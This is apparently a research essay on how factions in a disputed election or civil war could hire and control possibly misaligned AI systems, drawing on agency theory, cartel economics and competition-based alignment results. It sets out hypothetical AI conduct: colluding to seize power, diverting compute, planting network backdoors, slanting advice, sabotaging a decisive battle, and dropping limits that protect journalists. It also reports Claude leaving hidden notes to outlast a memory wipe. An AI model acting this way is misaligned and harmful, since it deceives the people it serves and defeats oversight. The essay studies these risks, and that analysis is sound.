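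Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* with Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, asked why AIs would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. A single AI could report all the others. Competition authorities exploit the same weakness in cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. Davidson thought that humans also have an advantage in making promises, because they can use legal institutions that they intend to keep. AIs plotting to seize power would be breaking the law and lying, so they would have little reason to trust each other. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win.

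Finnveden favoured offering deals to AIs but doubted that deals would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought it less than 50% likely that humans would make a large enough offer, even if a credible one could save them. Davidson replied that a few people would be enough to make an offer, and that an AI that gets most of what it wants from a small share wouldn't need a large one. Finnveden accepted this for such AIs. He also expected AIs to arrange for each to keep bargaining power after a takeover, instead of relying on promises. He thought that if the AIs were far more capable than people, humans probably couldn't judge which AI was telling the truth about the others.

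Much of this depends on whether AIs can trust each other more than they trust people. The broken truces in Andon Labs' tests suggest that current models can't rely on each other's word, at least when each is trying to make the most money. But those models had no way to bind themselves to a truce, and better commitment tools would help a cartel as much as any other agreement.

The kingmaker case also differs from the one Davidson and Finnveden discussed. Their AIs could overthrow humanity, but A and B need a human ally to turn their abilities into power. An alliance between A and B that excluded both factions would therefore have much less to divide, which makes it easier for a faction to win over one of the AIs. But the advantage Davidson sees in legal institutions is weak in a disputed election, because the factions are fighting over who controls the courts.

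## Which of an AI ally's gains does price competition leave untouched?

Suppose A and B do undercut each other, and the government hires A for 5. A could still take more than the agreed payment. It could ask for 1,000 chips when the work needs 800, and use the rest for a task of its own. It could build a backdoor into the government's networks to use after the war. It could recommend a slightly worse plan because that plan relies more on AI. Or it could work well for months and then fail in the decisive battle because the opposition has offered it something.

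Economists call such a gain an agency rent, which an agent earns because the party it works for can't fully observe its work. Some of these gains are easier to detect than others. A government that owns the chips can measure how A uses them, and a search might turn up a hidden login. Slanted advice is harder to detect, because nobody knows what the best advice would have been, and a failure in battle may look like bad luck.

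Researchers have seen mild versions of this behaviour. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, mention a safety test in which Claude expected its memory to be wiped and tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Phelps and Ranson (2023) found that shopping agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their user's objectives. Neither case involved rival suppliers, so we can't tell from them whether competition would have helped.

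### Can rivals bid away what an AI takes?

In his 2019 essay *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson considered whether more capable AIs would take more from the people they work for. He was responding to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that people would gradually lose control to systems that pursue easily measured goals or their own influence. Hanson took this to mean that agency problems would grow until AI left people far worse off. He knew of nothing in the large economic literature on agents that supports such a fear. Economists in that field usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, in effect infinitely smart, and still find modest rents. Hanson argues that if a twelve-year-old monarch needs help running a kingdom, it is far from obvious that the child does worse when the available ministers are more capable.

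Hanson also distinguishes agency rent from agency failure, which means getting less of what you want from an agent, whether or not the agent gains by it. Both tend to get worse when agents can hide more from their employer and from other agents, when results are noisy, when the parties are impatient or afraid of risk, and when an agent is hard to replace or can easily coordinate with others. Several of these conditions are present in a civil war, which involves secrecy, luck and desperate leaders. A second AI makes the first easier to replace but does little to change the other conditions, so even on Hanson's account an AI ally would be difficult to manage.

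Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that the existing models provide little evidence about AI either way. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, they found only two papers in which the agent reasons better than the employer. Most models also assume that the employer knows everything the agent could do, while many fears about AI concern actions that nobody has thought of. Carlier and Davidson suggested that guards who killed the kings they were protecting might be a closer parallel. Hanson objected that critics can dismiss any theory by pointing to its assumptions. He had claimed only that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents has to argue for that view.

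Carlier and Davidson also pointed out that an AI is much easier to copy than a skilled worker is to train, so competition among AIs might be fiercer and their agency rents smaller. Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, thought that competition should remove these rents altogether. He argued that agents would accept lower and lower pay until they had given up everything they expected to gain by shirking. Rents that lasted only for lack of competition seemed to him more like monopoly rents. Carlier and Davidson had written that agents would "inevitably" extract some agency rents, but changed this to say that the theory is consistent with agents doing so. They still expected AIs to earn some, because removing them all would take nearly perfect competition, which real markets hardly ever have.

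The election example shows when Wei Dai's argument holds. If any AI the government hires can secretly divert computing time worth 3 to itself, an AI that needs 5 in total will work for a payment of 2. Competition brings the price down to 2, so the AI earns no rent. If the lost computing time is also worth 3 to the government, the lower price exactly offsets the loss.

But if an AI could take 20, competition would have to push the price down to −15 to remove its rent. If the price can't go below 0, the AI keeps 15. What the AI takes may also harm the government far more than it benefits the AI. A hidden way into the networks might be worth 3 to A and do 30 in damage to the government if the opposition found it. Competition would remove A's rent, but the government would get a discount of only 3 and still have an agency failure.

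The AIs may also differ in how much they steal. If each needs 5 in total, and A expects to steal 3 while B expects to steal 1, A can work for 2 but B must charge 4. A government that looks only at the price will hire A, which steals more. Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme version, a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. When buyers can't perfectly distinguish the machines that copy themselves too fast from those that work properly, the fast copiers spread until people have nothing left to consume.

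For competition to protect the government as well as hold down the AI's rent, the government would have to know what each offer really costs, including what the AI will take. It would need to trace where the computing time goes, find every route the AI has into government networks, and compare the AI's advice with the best it could have given. Or it could pay by results, if it could reliably tell sabotage from bad luck. If it can do neither, it can't tell whether an offer of 2 is better than an offer of 4.

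B might not gain from exposing A, for a reason Gabaix and Laibson give in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. Their standard example is a cheap printer with expensive ink. A rival that teaches buyers to avoid the expensive ink may win no customers, because the buyers can now get the cheap printer without paying for its ink. Likewise, if B teaches the government to block A's diversion of computing time, the government can keep A at a price of 2. This reason for silence holds only if some buyers are unaware of the hidden charge. Leaders in a civil war would probably suspect that A was diverting computing time, but they wouldn't know how much.

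### What it costs to keep an AI honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller keeps promises that no court will enforce. In their model, buyers can't check before buying whether a product exceeds a minimum quality. If a seller cheats one buyer, all the others know by the next period and stop buying from it.

Even so, every seller cheats at the ordinary competitive price, because that price only covers the seller's costs and the seller loses nothing when customers leave. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality. Sellers supply good quality only if the price includes a premium and the future premiums are worth more than the gain from cheating once. Adam Smith had noticed something similar in 1776, when he wrote that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because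 customers trusted them with precious metals.

In the election, let *g* be what A would gain from one betrayal, *m* the monthly premium above its reservation price, and *r* the rate at which it discounts the future. Premiums that start next month and continue forever are worth *m*/*r* today, so A stays honest if

*m*/*r* ≥ *g*, which means *m* ≥ *rg*.

If a betrayal is worth 20 and A discounts at 10% a month, the premium must be at least 2 a month. The government should pay 7 a month instead of 5, and turn down any AI that offers to work for less. If competition brings the price down to 5, the premium disappears, and A has no reason to pass up the gain from betrayal.

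The premium needed to keep A honest is larger if the war may end soon. It must be at least *g*(1 − *δ*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the weight A puts on next month.

| Weight on next month (*δ*) | Premium needed | Price per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 13.3 | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 25 |
| Below 0.36 | More than 35 | More than the help is worth |

These figures assume that the government always discovers a betrayal. If it discovers only one in four, the premium in the first row rises from 2 to 8. If it discovers fewer than about 6%, no price it would pay is high enough.

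Patience therefore helps AIs keep the price at 40 without an agreement, but it also lets factions pay less to keep them honest. An AI earning a rent of 35 a month has a good deal to lose by being dishonest, so a faction that manages to start a price war may get cheaper help that it has more reason to distrust.

Klein and Leffler's punishment also works poorly in a war, because it requires buyers to recognise a seller that has cheated and tell one another. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no equivalent of the identity and registration systems that people and companies use, and might be able to erase or falsify their records. In the election, the government may not want to admit that its AI betrayed it, and the only other buyer is the opposition, which may have paid for the betrayal.

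Another difficulty, which Rasmusen and Perri raise in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, is that the buyer has to know the seller's costs. A price of 7 contains a premium of 2 if A's reservation price is 5, but none if it is 7. In their model, honest sellers prove that they earn a premium by spending money conspicuously. A could similarly work for free at first, which would make sense only if it expected to make up the loss later.

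Rival AIs could also restore the effect of competition by offering free work. A premium of 2 a month, starting now, is worth 22 to A at a discount rate of 10% a month. Each rival would do up to 22 worth of unpaid work to get the job, which would use up the premium's whole value. The winner would still have a reason to stay honest, because it could lose future premiums. But a wary government might refuse the free work.

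### Paying only after the work is checked

The government could instead pay after it has checked what A did, with a trustee holding the money in the meantime. If A would gain 20 from a betrayal, it must stand to lose at least 20 by failing the check. The competitive price is only 5, so the government would have to promise A 20 for the same help, which leaves A with a rent of 15 even if the check is always accurate.

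In a struggle for power, later verification is weakest against the most damaging betrayal, one by A that gives the opposition victory. The opposition would then control the computers, the records and the courts, and would have no reason to punish A. A foreign trustee could keep the money safe, but it would have to investigate in a country run by the side that benefited from the betrayal.

The government could avoid the investigation by paying A only if it wins. Suppose A's failure in the decisive battle would cut the government's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1. If the government promised A 50 on victory, failing on purpose would lower A's expected payment by 20, just enough to cancel the gain from betrayal. If A does its best, it collects the 50 half the time, or 25 on average. Its rent is 20, more than half of the 35 that a lone AI could earn from each faction. B might offer to work for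 less, but a smaller promise wouldn't keep B loyal either. If the opposition would pay its full 40 for A to fail, the government would have to promise 100, the full value of victory.

Such a promise also works only if A serves one side. If A serves both factions and each promises it 50, it collects 50 whoever wins and has no stake in the result. But if A serves only one faction and B only the other, the two AIs can again charge as much as one. To get both loyalty and a lower price, the factions would need a third AI. All of this assumes that A trusts the winner to pay.

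### Can differently misaligned AIs keep each other honest?

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives a more hopeful account, in which a user gets good advice from AIs that all have the wrong goals. The user, Alice, has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world. Several AIs, all called Bob, know things she doesn't, and each has its own preferences about what she should do. Each Bob commits in advance to a rule for answering her, much as a developer fixes a model's weights before release. Alice knows these rules, talks to the Bobs and then acts.

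The result depends on how the Bobs' goals relate to hers. Let *u* be how much Alice values an outcome and *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on be how much each Bob values it. There must be weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c*

is never more than *ε* away from *u*. In other words, Alice's goal must lie within the range that the Bobs' goals span, or close to it. Suppose a doctor consults several AIs, each of which wants patients to recover but also favours one company's drugs. If every company has an AI, the biases cancel out, and the average of the AIs' goals is the same as the doctor's.

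Under this condition, Alice does at least as well in any equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned AI, minus 2*ε*. In equilibrium, no Bob can gain by switching to the answers a perfectly aligned AI would give. Such a switch therefore can't improve the outcome as measured by a weighted average of the Bobs' goals. That average is nearly the same as Alice's own goal, so she can't gain much from the switch either, which means she was already doing nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI. The error *ε* counts twice because the argument substitutes the average for Alice's goal both before and after the switch.

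The proof also requires that Alice make the same decision whichever Bob switches. This holds if a perfectly aligned AI could tell her what her best action is. It also holds if she tests all the Bobs and then uses only the one that serves her best, which is roughly what a faction would do when choosing an AI after a trial.

The paper's tests support the idea that a mix of goals can come closer to a person's than any single one. One test compared people's average film ratings with the varying ratings a language model gave under 100 differently worded prompts. The best weighted combination of the model's ratings had about 75% less error than the ratings from the best single prompt. A similar test on ethical judgements cut the error by about 52%, but the "human" answers came from the same language model, so the test couldn't detect biases shared across all the prompts. In small simulations of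 the choice between AIs, Alice usually gained a good deal from having two AIs instead of one.

Near-identical AIs are likely to fail the condition. Suppose A and B both favour plans that leave AIs with permanent access to the state's networks, and value such plans 20 more than the government does. Any average of their goals has the same bias. The constant *c* can offset half of it, so *ε* is 10, and the theorem allows the two AIs to steer the government into a plan that is up to 20 worse. If each AI instead wants access only for itself and is equally opposed to the other having it, their biases cancel and the guarantee holds again. So although similar AIs compete harder on price, a faction that wants honest advice needs AIs whose hidden aims conflict.

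More suppliers help only if their errors are independent. The paper considers developers who all try to give their AIs the user's goals but make random errors. With ten possible actions, ten possible states and goals measured from 0 to 1, its formula shows that 415 separately drawn AIs are enough to be 95% sure that the average of their goals is within 0.1 of the user's. Fewer might be enough, since the formula is cautious. But copies of a single model count as one draw, and models trained on similar data by similar methods might share many of their errors.

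Another problem with the election is that A and B don't care who wins. No average of their goals can reflect the government's wish to win, so the theorem guarantees the government nothing. A payment that depends on victory would give them a reason to care, but competition tends to shrink that payment. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* extends the theory to many users and assumes that each user matters to at least one provider. Two factions at war would therefore each need an AI with some stake in what they do.

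The theorem also assumes that the AIs stick to the rules Alice has seen. An AI that performs well in a trial but withholds help on the day of the battle breaks that assumption, so the theorem offers little protection against such an AI.

### Competing by dropping conditions

An AI can also make its offer more attractive by dropping its limits on what a faction may do with its help. Rasmusen and Perri note that cartel members can cheat through secret price cuts or by competing in ways other than price. AIs that keep their price at 40, or at the 7 needed for trust, would have the same incentive.

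Suppose A and B both refuse to help either faction track down journalists. A faction would gain 10 if its AI agreed to help and its enemy's AI refused. As long as both AIs refuse, neither faction has an advantage. If A drops its refusal, both factions will prefer A, even at a price almost 10 higher than B's. B then has to drop its refusal too. The factions are again evenly matched and the price is back where it started, but both AIs will now help track down journalists.

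An AI will give up a condition more readily when it cares little about the condition and the condition heavily burdens the faction. It might accept less money to keep a promise that nobody will retrain it. It will probably give up limits that protect strangers first, unless it cares strongly about them. Hadfield and Koh see a related danger when people can choose the preferences of the AI agents that bargain for them. Each side may choose a tougher agent, until the agents destroy the gains they were supposed to divide.

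There is little direct evidence on whether AI suppliers compete in this way. The Defense Department replaced Claude over conditions of use, so at least one large buyer cares enough about them to change supplier, but this doesn't show that the other companies loosened their terms to get the work. Those conditions also came from a developer, which answers to customers, employees and courts. A misaligned AI that deals with a faction in secret has none of these to stop it from giving up a limit that protects other people.
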